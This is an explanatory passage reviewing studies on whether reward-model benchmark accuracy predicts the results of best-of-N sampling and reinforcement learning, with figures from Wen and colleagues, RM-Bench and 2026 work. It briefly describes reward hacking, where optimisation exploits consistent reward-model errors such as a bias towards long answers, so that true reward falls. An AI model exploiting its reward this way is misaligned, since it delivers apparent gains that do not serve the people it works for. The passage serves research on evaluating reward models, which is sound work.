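Most chat prompts have no answer key, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used one reward model as the true standard for others. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. They defined accuracy as how often the copy and the true reward agree on which of two answers is better.

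Wen and colleagues then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model. Let $J$ be the average true reward of a language model's answers. They measured success as

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original language model, $\pi$ the one optimised against the copy, and $\pi^*$ the one optimised against the true reward. If the true reward starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with the true standard but only 2.5 with the copy, the result is 0.75.

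On RewardBench's pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, mainly because reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results. In reinforcement learning, the most accurate copy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52 among the nine, compared with 0.31 for a copy chosen at random.

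If a copy's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough. Suppose its score is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. When optimisation raises the copy's score, the share of the gain that is real is $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2)$. Wen and colleagues relate this share to accuracy numerically, but for random pairs of answers there is also an exact formula. With accuracy $a$,

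$$\text{real share of the gain} = \sin^2\!\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

An accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that about 90% is. The copies didn't all follow this curve. With one reward model as the true standard, the true reward hardly fell under heavy optimisation, but with another it fell for nearly every copy. Consistent errors, such as a bias towards long answers, could cause such a fall because optimisation can exploit them on every prompt.

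### Quality rank, authorship and number of answers

Wen and colleagues next changed the answers used to measure accuracy. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy and success when a single model wrote both answers in every pair.

| Who wrote the answers | Best of N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, the model being optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
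| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Answers from the model being optimised, which are the ones the reward model will have to score, had the highest correlation for reinforcement learning but the lowest for best-of-N sampling.

The quality of the two answers mattered more. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by true reward and drew the chosen and rejected ones from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted success in best-of-N sampling when the chosen answers came from the middle and the rejected ones from lower down. For reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs had chosen answers from near the top and rejected ones from the middle. They attribute this to reinforcement learning changing the language model more, so that the reward model compares better answers. If so, accuracy on pairs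 with a very bad rejected answer predicts reinforcement learning results poorly, even when the chosen answer is excellent.

Using all ten pairs from five answers per prompt, rather than a single pair, slightly raised the correlation with reinforcement learning results, from 0.64 to 0.67. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers to each prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. For a fixed number of human comparisons, extra answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-N results but made no clear difference for reinforcement learning.

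The choice of prompts mattered too. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N success on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other subjects. In reinforcement learning, the correlation between maths accuracy and success on maths was only 0.15.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kim and co-authors recommend drawing answers from many models, while Wen and colleagues find that it matters little which model wrote them. Their correlations aren't directly comparable, because Kim and co-authors report squared values and Wen and colleagues don't. A squared correlation of 0.82 is a correlation of 0.91, and Wen and colleagues' 0.65 would be 0.42 when squared.

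The studies differ mainly in which answers a single model wrote. In Kim and co-authors' single-model designs, GPT-4o wrote every correct solution and another model wrote every wrong one, so authorship revealed which solution was correct. In Wen and colleagues' single-model sets, the same model wrote both answers, and the true reward determined which was better. Their experiment therefore didn't include the difference in authorship that caused the problem in Kim and co-authors' study.

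The two studies also used different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues' ten shared a starting point and, apart from the flipped labels, the same training data, in which the chosen and rejected answers had been balanced for length. These models probably react to a given writing style in similar ways, so an artifact would shift their scores together without changing their ranking. The 14 in the maths study came from different developers, and a change of author raised some of their scores by 30 points and lowered others by 75. A public benchmark also has to compare reward models from different developers, so the maths study is closer to its situation.

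In the RM-Bench-style maths design, having GPT-4o write both the correct and the wrong solutions wasn't enough: the squared correlation with $\gamma$ was only 0.41, or 0.34 when counting only pairs in the same style. GPT-4o's mistakes may differ from those of the weaker models whose solutions the reward models had to choose from, and a test with only one wrong solution per problem covers few kinds of mistake. A comparison of ten reward models that differ only in label noise would be unlikely to reveal this problem, because they probably don't specialise in different mistakes. For maths, at least, the safest interpretation is that the correct and wrong solutions should all come from the same varied pool.

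### RM-Bench's own evidence

Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores correlate at 0.55 with the results of language models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. They used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, and tested the language models on maths, code and safety.

The reported p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each subject. Even if these points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.55 correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85. They aren't independent, because they come from only four reward models. Liu and colleagues also used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code varies less in style. That choice is reasonable, but with so few points a different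 one could change the result noticeably. They warn that the correlation may not hold for other starting models or training methods.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either comparison of designs in 2026, but several studies test parts of their conclusions. The closest, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted this improvement markedly less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training, which supports Wen and colleagues' finding that the choice of prompts matters.

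Shang and colleagues argue that whether an error does harm depends on the language model being trained. Suppose its current answers score 2.0 on average, and a reward model gives the chosen answer 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5. The order is wrong, but training generally moves the language model away from both. Shang and colleagues therefore count an error only if a rejected answer outscores both the chosen answer and the language model's average. This measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlations were still low. Under this measure, the same item can be informative for one language model and nearly useless for another.

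They also tried giving more weight to answers the language model was likely to write. Their theory suggested this should help, but it didn't help consistently. Wen and colleagues similarly found no clear advantage in using answers from the model being optimised.

Ma and colleagues report that scores on Personalized RewardBench predict best-of-N and reinforcement learning results significantly better than scores on other benchmarks. They appear to grade those results by the same kind of personal criteria that decide the benchmark's labels, which would explain some of the advantage. A benchmark with the same prompts but answers written in a different way might predict the results just as well.

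Other work suggests that better answer pairs can improve benchmarks only to a limited extent. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that among reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, higher RewardBench scores didn't always lead to better chat results. Training with the smallest reward model also tended to produce longer answers. *R-Align* (2026) tested judge models that explain their choices, and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between their accuracy on three benchmarks and the results of training with them. On one of these benchmarks, HelpSteer3, all the judges scored between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. When the score also took the judges' stated reasons into account, its correlation with the training results was 0.95.
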